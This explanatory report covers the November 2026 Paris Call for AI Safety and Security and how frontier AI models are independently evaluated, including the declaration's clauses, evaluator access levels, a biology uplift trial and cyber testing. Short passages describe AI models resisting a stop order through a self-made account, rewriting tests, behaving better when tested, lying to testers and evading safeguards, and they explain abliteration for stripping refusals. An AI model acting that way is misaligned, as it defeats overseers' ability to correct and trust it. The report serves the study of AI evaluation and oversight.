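# Independent evaluation of advanced AI models under the Paris Call of November 2026

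## The Paris meeting and the basic ideas of AI evaluation

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in Paris on 9 November 2026. It is a declaration on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The signatories committed to build a common way of evaluating these models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to warn one another of serious incidents. The declaration is a political statement that creates no agency and sets no penalties.

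Much of the Paris Call depends on evaluation, the structured testing of a model. The signatories endorsed testing by outsiders and agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations and to create a shared public repository. They did not name the outsiders, settle how much of a company's models and records these people may see, or define "non-sensitive". The developers' promise on shutdown is firmer. They are to have mechanisms for stopping the models under their control, even during training, and an inspector could ask to see one work. The promise on evaluation is too vague to check in this way. A company could claim to have kept it whether it let a contractor try its public chatbot for an afternoon or let inspectors work in its offices for a year.

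Two other documents have nearly the same name. The Paris Call of 2018 is about security in cyberspace, and the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), dated 2 December, is about European competitiveness.

### The meeting of 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly gathering on international cooperation. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online, in *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), had announced it as a "Global Tech Thinkers" meeting of practitioners, researchers and industry figures. The meeting turned out larger, with about 50 participants by Macron's count, some in Paris and others on video, including heads of state and government. In his post on X, which Open Magazine translated in *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety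 Priorities*, he put independent and public assessment of the most advanced models first among three priorities.

The Élysée's list of participants, reported by the news agency dpa in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), named the leaders of eight countries besides France: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft joined them, as did representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. The list had no official representative of the European Union, although the EU writes the common rules for three of the governments that signed.

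The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The two governments probably had different reasons. Ten days later, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Google's absence matters more for evaluation, because Google builds frontier models and would not be bound by a common framework among the signatories. Governments can still press Google separately. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about AI risk on 28 November.

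### Who signed

The published lists of endorsers differ. The earlier one is on the Prime Minister of Canada's official page of 9 November, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It includes six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. It also includes four civil-society bodies and their representatives: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI (Henry Papadatos), AI Safety Connect (Nicolas Miailhe) and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri (Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde). According to the page, the statement remains open to new endorsements.

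The next morning the Dutch government posted the same declaration under another title, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with a longer list of states. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined the first six, making nine. These are France and the eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting. The Dutch page dates all nine signatures to 9 November, but press reports of 10 November still listed only the first six.

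The Dutch list of companies leaves out only Sakana AI, a Tokyo firm. Neither government explained the change. The Dutch page also leaves out all four civil-society bodies, so it may simply be incomplete, and Sakana AI's absence is weak evidence of a withdrawal. The wording also varies slightly. The French president's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy lacks the word.

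The British signature is a change of course. In February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the statement of an earlier AI summit in Paris. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, as ITPro reported in *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The 2026 declaration covers security, including cyberattacks and weapons, but whether it has more practical clarity is open to doubt, at least on evaluation. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), which 10 Downing Street published on the day of the call, reports that Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute but does not mention a signature.

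Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, build frontier models. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mostly hosts models that others publish, so a promise to have frontier models tested requires very little of these three.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The evaluator sets a task, decides beforehand what counts as success, and fixes conditions such as which tools the model may use, how long it may run, and how many attempts it gets. To test hacking, for instance, an evaluator can build a practice network with a known weakness and hide a phrase on one of its machines, so that a model that returns the phrase has shown it can break in. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the evaluator repeats the test and reports how often the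 model succeeds.

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. A driving test shows that a driver can keep to the speed limit, but not how fast they drive on an empty road at night.

In a capability test, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance by using better instructions, more tools, more attempts and sometimes extra training, which specialists call elicitation. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, since somebody with more time or better tools might succeed. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The number of attempts also matters. Even if a model succeeds only once in ten tries, a criminal who can run it twenty times has about an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent.

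A propensity test measures what a model does by itself, so the evaluator must avoid pushing it towards any particular behaviour. One way is to set a task that the model cannot finish honestly and count how often it fakes a result. Such tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it. Even 3,000 runs without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. A product with a million conversations a day could still have nearly a thousand bad ones daily. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and running the same test more times does not solve this problem.

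A model's safeguards affect what people can get it to do. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters to block them. In red-teaming, evaluators try to get past these safeguards with disguised or persistent requests to find out how much effort it takes.

### Misuse and loss of control

The signatories singled out two kinds of danger for these tests. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm. A swindler might, for example, have a chatbot write to a pensioner in the style of her grandson, asking for money. The declaration is concerned with graver cases, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The British government said that the speed and nature of a November 2026 cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations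 were still under way.

In misuse, the harmful intent comes from the user, so an evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The model's propensities matter less because the user is trying to override them.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. If an AI assistant managing an office's mailbox begins to delete important letters, that is an ordinary mistake. If the owner tells it to stop and it carries on through a second account it has opened for itself, the owner has lost control of it, though on a small scale and presumably not for long. The worry about frontier models is that this could happen with a system that people cannot simply unplug. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement of 30 November, Burnham described one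 route to loss of control, in which AI improves itself without human direction and in ways people cannot fully understand. The first safeguard he asked other countries to agree on was that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Another was that independent experts can check on the developers.

To judge this risk, an evaluator has to know both whether a model could escape correction and whether it would try. A model that could hide its actions from its operators but never does is less worrying than one that occasionally does. If a model tries clumsily and fails, its successors may still succeed. Whether a model would try is harder to determine from outside the company, which is why it matters so much that the declaration does not mention access.

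### How much an evaluator may see

An evaluation's access level is how much the evaluator may see and use. There are many gradations, but four levels cover most cases.

An evaluator testing the public product opens an account like any customer. This level of access is right for finding out what a criminal could do today with a paid account and the safeguards in place, but it is poor for measuring what the model itself can do. When the model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The test also comes after release, and the company may change the model partway through or close the evaluator's account because of repeated questions about pathogens.

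A developer can give the evaluator a version of the model without its safeguards, meaning without filters or the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can then measure the model's capabilities directly. This matters even if the public version refuses every harmful request, because users find ways around safeguards and anyone who stole the model could remove them with further training. If the developer grants this access before release, the findings can still affect the decision to release.

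**The model's internals.** A model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, and computes further numbers as it processes each request. An evaluator with access to these numbers can look for signs that the model recognises a test, and can alter them so that it no longer does and see whether its behaviour changes. Further training can bring out abilities that a model did not show when asked. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal a plan that does not appear in the answer. None of these methods is reliable enough to establish a model's propensities on its own, but without them the evaluator can observe only the model's outward behaviour.

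With **staff-like access**, the evaluator works much as an employee does, using unreleased models, reading training records, incident logs and internal documents, and questioning colleagues. This is the only level at which an outsider can learn how the company uses its models internally, whether the model under test is the one that customers get, and which results the company left out of its public report. Loss of control could begin with an unreleased model that the company uses for its own research, which customers cannot see. Customers also cannot check whether developers are able to shut down models during training and internal use, as they have promised.

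The levels of access are different for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Evaluators can remove the safeguards and study the internals without asking permission, and so can criminals. The developer usually still keeps its training records and internal documents private.

Having access to information does not give an evaluator the right to publish it. An evaluator who works in the company's offices may have to submit every report for redaction, while a customer who tests the public product can usually publish whatever they find.

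### Who does the testing

Most evaluation is first-party, meaning the developer tests its own model. The developer has full access and knows the model better than anyone, but it also has a commercial interest in favorable results. It typically reports the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers have to trust that the company ran the right tests and reported any unfavorable results.

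An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Some are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A government can let its testers use secret knowledge about weapons, which a company or charity may not lawfully hold, and it can legally require developers to give access. But its testers work for ministers, who may also be seeking investment from the same companies. Other evaluators are private third parties, such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete. Private evaluators do not answer to ministers, but unless a law gives them a right of access, they need the developer's permission to test anything beyond the public product, and the developer may not invite them back if their findings embarrass it.

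## What the declaration promises on evaluation, clause by clause

The Dutch government's website lists the Paris Call as a "diplomatic statement", a fair description of its legal weight. States that want to be legally bound make treaties with one another or with international organisations. Companies and charities cannot join a treaty, but they signed the Paris Call alongside presidents and prime ministers. No parliament has to ratify the text, and no court can order a signatory to carry it out under international law. A signatory that breaks its commitments risks little beyond embarrassment.

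Consumer law might offer a way round this. In the EU, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaches it may be guilty of misleading its customers, but only if the commitment was firm and verifiable. A court would first have to accept that the Paris Call is such a code. The developers' promise to have shutdown mechanisms might then pass the test, but the promises on evaluation very probably wouldn't, because of their wording. Four clauses of the full text, which the Government of the Netherlands published, relate to evaluation.

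### The common framework

Policy makers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want its methods to focus on dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains, and on the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A model becomes more autonomous as it works longer, and on more things, without a person approving each step. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Evaluators have to look at both properties, because an autonomous model may still do what its developers intended, and a misaligned one may be too weak to do harm.

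The clause's choice of subjects is probably its most useful feature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have agreed in writing, with nine governments, that a common framework should cover both loss of control and malicious users. They would now find it awkward to tell an evaluator that such tests are irrelevant.

Their obligation to build the framework is much weaker. All three groups share the job, so no single signatory is at fault if the framework is never built. Common standards and tools "would" support it, but nobody has committed to writing them. The framework is also meant to build on existing ones, and the large developers already have their own. A company can truthfully report that it is helping to establish a common framework if it sends someone to a few meetings.

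Common standards would be useful because developers now choose their own test conditions. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each able to break into a practice network in one try out of five. One developer gives its model a single attempt at each such task and reports a success rate of 20%. The other allows ten attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt works, and reports 89%. Both developers are reporting honestly, but a minister who compared the figures would conclude that the second model was far more dangerous. The signatories are evidently aware of the problem, since they recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, can help make methods and results "more comparable", but they gave the network no task or money for this.

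### Independent evaluation under national authorities

In the declaration's broadest pledge on outside testing, all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised. Those authorities are to oversee compliance throughout a model's life, "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

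Strict compliance requires nothing in a country that has no safety standards for frontier models. An authority may also recognise standards that others wrote, including the industry itself.

It is also unclear which authority is competent for which company. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the United States did not sign. In the EU, the European Commission, which is not a national authority, supervises the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Read literally, the promise of France, Finland and the Netherlands therefore leaves out the body that does most of this work in the EU. The drafters may well have meant to include the Commission, but it did not sign either.

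Because the wording ties third-party evaluation to compliance, an evaluator's main job would be to confirm that a company meets a standard, and the evaluator may have no reason to look further. This works well for well-understood dangers. But nobody yet knows what a complete standard for loss of control would contain, so evaluators also need the freedom to look for problems that no standard mentions.

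The signatories appointed nobody to judge whether an evaluator is credible, competent and independent. Independence is the hardest to judge. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and the law treats those auditors as independent only because it limits what else they may sell to the same client and a regulator oversees them. The signatories adopted no such rules, so a consultancy that earns most of its income from one developer could arguably qualify as independent.

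The grammar allows two readings of the phrase "across the model lifecycle". A demanding government could argue that outside evaluators must start work before release, because a model's life begins with training and may include months of use inside the company. The company could reply that the phrase describes how long the standards apply, not when evaluators must start.

### What the developers promised for themselves

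Developers of frontier models made a separate pledge, with many more qualifications. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The pledge also requires that this support be "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

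Proportionality is sensible, since inspecting a company that makes video avatars would achieve little. But the developer judges the risk, and outside evaluation is meant to check that judgement. A company that underestimates its model's risk will conclude in good faith that the model needs little outside testing.

"Support" could range from a few free accounts to a copy of the model without its safeguards. The disclosure promise has fewer conditions, but it does not specify who should be told about risks. It also covers only "known" risks, so a developer has nothing to disclose about a danger it did not look for.

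The reference to existing practices weakens the pledge most. A developer that runs its own tests, publishes a system card, and pays a security firm to attack its public chatbot for two weeks each year could sign the Paris Call and change nothing. It would have disclosed the risks it knows about and supported an evaluator it considers qualified, to the extent it finds appropriate and in keeping with its existing practice. If asked about the common framework and the repository, it could say that talks are continuing. A critic would find it hard to point to a broken promise. Even a developer that has never given outsiders access could answer that it has no existing arrangements to be consistent with.

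A government could reply that the developers also signed the general pledge on third-party evaluation, which is not qualified by "as appropriate". When a specific provision of a contract conflicts with a general one, lawyers usually let the specific one prevail, which would favour the company. But no judge will interpret the Paris Call, so the government can still insist on the general pledge and see whether the company gives way.

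The other reply is that existing practices can also constrain developers. If a developer now lets outside evaluators work in its offices and later shuts them out, it will depart from existing practice and owe an explanation. The condition may therefore set a minimum standard for the most open companies, but it requires almost nothing of the rest.

The developers' statement about open-weight models is weaker still. They "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove a model's safeguards, and name one technique, abliteration. In abliteration, someone with a model's weights compares its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits it out. The altered model then answers most of what it used to refuse. An evaluator could measure how much skill and money this takes for a given model and how dangerous the altered model is. The developers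 did not promise such a test, and agreed only that it is important to address the risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

### Publishing the findings

The signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared repository that anyone can consult. This is the declaration's most relevant promise to the public, and also its most ambiguous.

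The signatories are speaking together, so "ours" most naturally covers any test that one of them runs. That would include tests by the British AI Security Institute, which belongs to a government that signed, and OpenAI's tests of its own models. It is less clear whether "ours" covers tests by outside evaluators who did not sign, such as METR, which is on neither published list of signatories. If METR tests an OpenAI model, OpenAI can say the findings are METR's, and METR has made no promise under the declaration. The duty to publish would then not cover many of the independent evaluations that the signatories say they want.

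A broader reading would include every evaluation of a signatory's model, whoever carries it out. "Our evaluations" could also mean only those under the common framework, and then the duty to publish would not begin until the framework exists. The standardised format doesn't exist yet either, and a reluctant company could delay publishing until it does.

The word "non-sensitive" gives the holder of a finding considerable freedom to decide whether to publish it. Step-by-step instructions for getting past a filter on pathogen questions are sensitive. The fact that the filter fails once in fifty attempts is less so, although it might encourage people to keep trying. If an evaluator finds that a model lied to its testers, publication would mainly embarrass the developer. The signatories did not distinguish danger to the public from damage to a company's business or reputation, and they named nobody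 to review a decision to withhold.

Some findings that are too dangerous to publish could still reach governments. In a separate clause on incidents, the signatories recognise the value of sharing information on "material precursor signals of serious harm", which might include an alarming test result, but they do not promise to share it.

The repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. "Could" makes all of these optional, so the signatories would keep their promise even if the repository held only protocols and tools. Those are means of testing, which would be useful to other evaluators but would give the public no information about any particular model.

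President Macron overstated the declaration in his summary. In the French post that Stanciuc reproduced, he wrote that all the participants had made commitments, including to better evaluation of the most advanced models' risks "de façon indépendante et publique" (independently and publicly). But the US Treasury Secretary took part and his government did not sign. The phrase "independently and publicly" is a more serious problem, because the signatories endorsed independent evaluation in one place and agreed to publish findings of "our evaluations" in another. They did not promise that the same evaluation would be both independent and public. A company could let an outsider test its model in confidence, publish the results of its own tests, and claim to have kept both promises. Open Magazine went slightly further in its English summary, reporting that the participants backed "independent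 public assessments".

### What the signatories left out

The signatories named no evaluators and no body that could accredit them. They set no minimum level of access and did not require testing before release. They also set no risk thresholds, which are levels of danger, fixed in advance, at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back. Without thresholds, every signatory could accept an alarming result as correct and none would have to act on it.

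The repository has no host, budget or opening date, and no signatory faces a penalty for doing nothing. The closest thing to enforcement is policy makers' promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that a company had hidden a bad test result could use one if the concern was about "systemic risks". Policy makers also recognised a need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, and future laws on this could give companies a financial reason to test well.

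Some of these gaps are understandable. A short political text is the wrong place to set the number of attempts in a hacking test, and governments with different laws could hardly have agreed on penalties quickly. The missing deadline is harder to excuse, because the signatories could have promised to open the repository by a certain month without first settling any of the technical questions.

The French and Dutch versions include verification, which means checking a claim against evidence, among the urgent aims, but the Canadian version does not. The Prime Minister of Canada posted the text at 13:40, apparently Ottawa time, which would be 55 minutes before the Élysée did. The Canadians may have posted a slightly earlier draft, though they edited the page that evening and did not add the word. The difference suggests that someone cared enough about verification to add or remove it, but it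 has no practical effect for now because the word does not appear in the commitments in any version.

### The Seoul commitments and the Call for Control

Governments and companies had made firmer statements earlier. Companies made promises about their own conduct in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026, political leaders told companies what they wanted from them in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Paris signatories cite both as groundwork.

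| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | About 20 governments and the European Commission | Governments, companies and civil-society bodies |
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider the results "as appropriate" | Leaders ask all companies for it | All endorse it; developers support it "as appropriate" |
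| Evaluators' access | Unspecified | Sufficient to assess the risks | Unspecified |
| Testing before release | Companies assess risks before deployment | Mandatory | Unspecified |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | States meet when a model crosses one | None |
| Deadline | February 2025, for safety frameworks | None | None |

Each company in Seoul agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model. The companies were much vaguer about outsiders, agreeing to explain how, "if at all", governments, researchers and the public took part in assessing risks. Their exception for secrets, however, was more precise than the word "non-sensitive". A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial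 information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

Most of the frameworks did appear. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which later signed the Paris Call, and Google and Meta, which did not. Mistral AI, another company that signed both texts, missed the February 2025 deadline. The companies chose their own thresholds and could revise them, so the frameworks varied widely. Still, anyone could now compare what a developer had promised with what it did.

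The vaguer parts fared worse. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, brief safety document about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments, citing the delay and the lack of detail on outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and it would have been hard to decide anyway because the commitments contained so little about outside testing.

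On this evidence, a voluntary text can work when it names a document and a date. For evaluation, the Paris signatories named a repository but no date, and they kept the words "as appropriate". The five companies that signed both texts are presumably still politically bound by their Seoul commitments, including those on thresholds. The other five, among them Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, never made the Seoul commitments, and the Paris Call does not contain equivalent ones.

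The Call for Control, which came seven weeks before the Paris meeting, said that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators to judge the risks. It also asked UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

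"Sufficient access" is less precise than a list of what an evaluator may see, but it gives a purpose by which to judge the access. An evaluator who got only a customer account could say publicly that this was not enough to assess loss of control, and the company would have to argue that it was. The Paris wording gives an evaluator no basis for that objection. "Mandatory" is less firm than it looks, because the leaders asked companies to write the testing into their own safety protocols and did not say they would pass laws to require it.

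The Finnish page of 21 September lists leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement was open to new endorsements, so another country had possibly joined. France, the United Kingdom, Japan, the United States, China and India had not signed. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Britain's absence was odd because Prime Minister Burnham had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

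Five of the six governments on the first Paris list had signed the September text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, the host, had not. The five had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access in September, but in November they accepted a declaration with neither. They may still have wanted both and accepted softer wording so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would sign. They may also have done so to accommodate France, Britain and Japan. No companies signed the September text, so these three have made only the weaker of the two promises.

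### The objection that the Call lacks teeth

The day after the signing, Stanciuc reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent non-profit in Paris, thought the Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc also noted the absence of shared risk limits, a subject on which CeSIA had already campaigned. In September 2025, CeSIA (2025) publicised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. CeSIA argued that only an international agreement, not separate national efforts, could manage a technology that crosses borders. The Paris Call was signed less than two months before the end-of-2026 deadline and sets no red lines.

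CeSIA had been just as unimpressed by an earlier declaration, from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Delegations from more than 80 countries arranged their conclusions there under seven "chakras", or pillars. CeSIA titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

The objection is plainly correct about enforcement. It is also strong about risk limits, because evaluation is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. But limits also depend on evaluation. If governments agreed that no developer may release a model that can copy itself to other computers and resist removal, they would need a test for that ability and evaluators with enough access to run it. A common framework for evaluation could supply the test. The Paris Call is a reasonable first step if the limits follow, but it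 would achieve little without them.

Some safety organisations did sign, including LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI, and SaferAI, a French group that rates how well developers manage risk. The Prime Minister of Canada lists both as signatories without giving their reasons. They may still agree with CeSIA about limits. Bengio had signed the appeal for red lines, and CeSIA planned to present that appeal at an event of AI Safety Connect, which has also signed the Paris Call. The dispute may be mostly about tactics, specifically whether it is worth signing a weak text on the way to a stronger one.

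There is a good case for signing. The companies have accepted in writing that outsiders should evaluate frontier models and that those evaluations should test for loss of control. An organisation that also signed is well placed to ask them in six months what they have done about it. A stronger text was available in September, but no company signed it.

The case against the declaration is that a weak declaration can take the place of a stronger one. A company can cite its signature as proof that it takes safety seriously, and a government can cite the meeting as a reason to put off legislation. Supporters can take some encouragement from Seoul, since most of the companies there published the frameworks they had promised. But those companies had a specific document to write and a deadline less than nine months away.

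## How misuse and loss of control are tested in practice

The Paris signatories want a common framework that covers misuse and loss of control, and they can build on existing tests. Evaluators already give people a model and measure whether it helps them do something dangerous. They also have models work alone and record how far they get and how they behave. These methods are good enough to change what companies release, but they have weaknesses that affect how far published results can be trusted. Some of the tests also caused damage in 2026.

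### A biology trial with 153 beginners

Frontier models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory biology, but such tests cannot show whether a beginner with a chatbot would succeed at the bench, where much depends on steady hands and noticing when cells look wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized controlled trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

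The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks, which included measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and assembling DNA. Three of the tasks together represented the core of making a virus. The trial used a virus that researchers work with routinely and that is not known to cause disease. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included items they did not need.

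The internet-only group served as the control. A determined beginner can learn a lot from search engines and videos, so the danger that AI adds is the difference between the two groups, which specialists call uplift. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines, and stopped participants from asking for help on forums. The other group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Two couriers collected and shuffled everyone's samples so that the scorers did not know which group each sample came from.

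The team registered its main outcome in advance, so it could not later switch to one with more favourable results. It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference (p = 0.759). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

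### What "no significant difference" means

The trial produced only nine successes in total, too few to establish that AI did not help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI either cutting a beginner's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

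The researchers had expected many more participants to succeed. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

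The absolute numbers are more informative than the comparison. Of the 77 people who had AI, 73 failed, despite having a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Even allowing for chance, the true success rate for people like them was probably below 13%. The models of mid-2025 may have helped, but they did not enable most beginners to do this work.

Weaker evidence suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised the pooled analysis after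 the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the interval's upper limit is useful to policy makers because it implies that a tenfold effect on beginners is very unlikely.

Participants may have
 used the models badly, which could partly explain the result. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models also often recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task, a mistake that a beginner would have difficulty noticing.

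How far the result applies to a real attacker is a matter of judgement, because the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they worked alone, had only four hours' training in using AI, and could not study at home. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

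The trial's funding and publication review are also relevant to the Paris Call. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts approved publication after considering the risks. The paper includes success counts for every task. The board is a practical example of how to decide which findings are "non-sensitive", although each funder had a seat on it.

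The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that already exist. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, the one for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

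The trial does not contradict Anthropic's caution about Opus 5.5, because the models are different and a developer has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run an eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues published almost six months after their last session, so a company that waited for evidence of this quality would be deciding on safeguards for a model its customers had already stopped using.

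### A cyber test with an uncertain answer

In cyber misuse, a model can do much of the harmful work itself, so an evaluator can test it directly on a practice target, without human beginners. OpenAI did this with Astra, a model it was then developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that, based on its internal evaluations, OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

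OpenAI's answer was a judgement about a threshold, which can be more honest than a score because a short run of failures doesn't show that a model is incapable. If a model fails in all 30 attempts to break into a well-defended system, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, each perhaps needing many hours of computing. "Cannot rule out" therefore covers everything from a model that nearly succeeded to one that OpenAI had no time to test properly. An outside reader would need to know the number of attempts, the time allowed and the type of target to tell the difference.

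The finding led OpenAI to delay its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns. Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI officials said on 1 September that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model, and needed extra layers of safety during development as well as at release.

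### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

A serious loss of control would require a model that can carry out a long plan without help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the best-known measure of this capability, the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of human working time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks whose results a computer can check. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses estimates.

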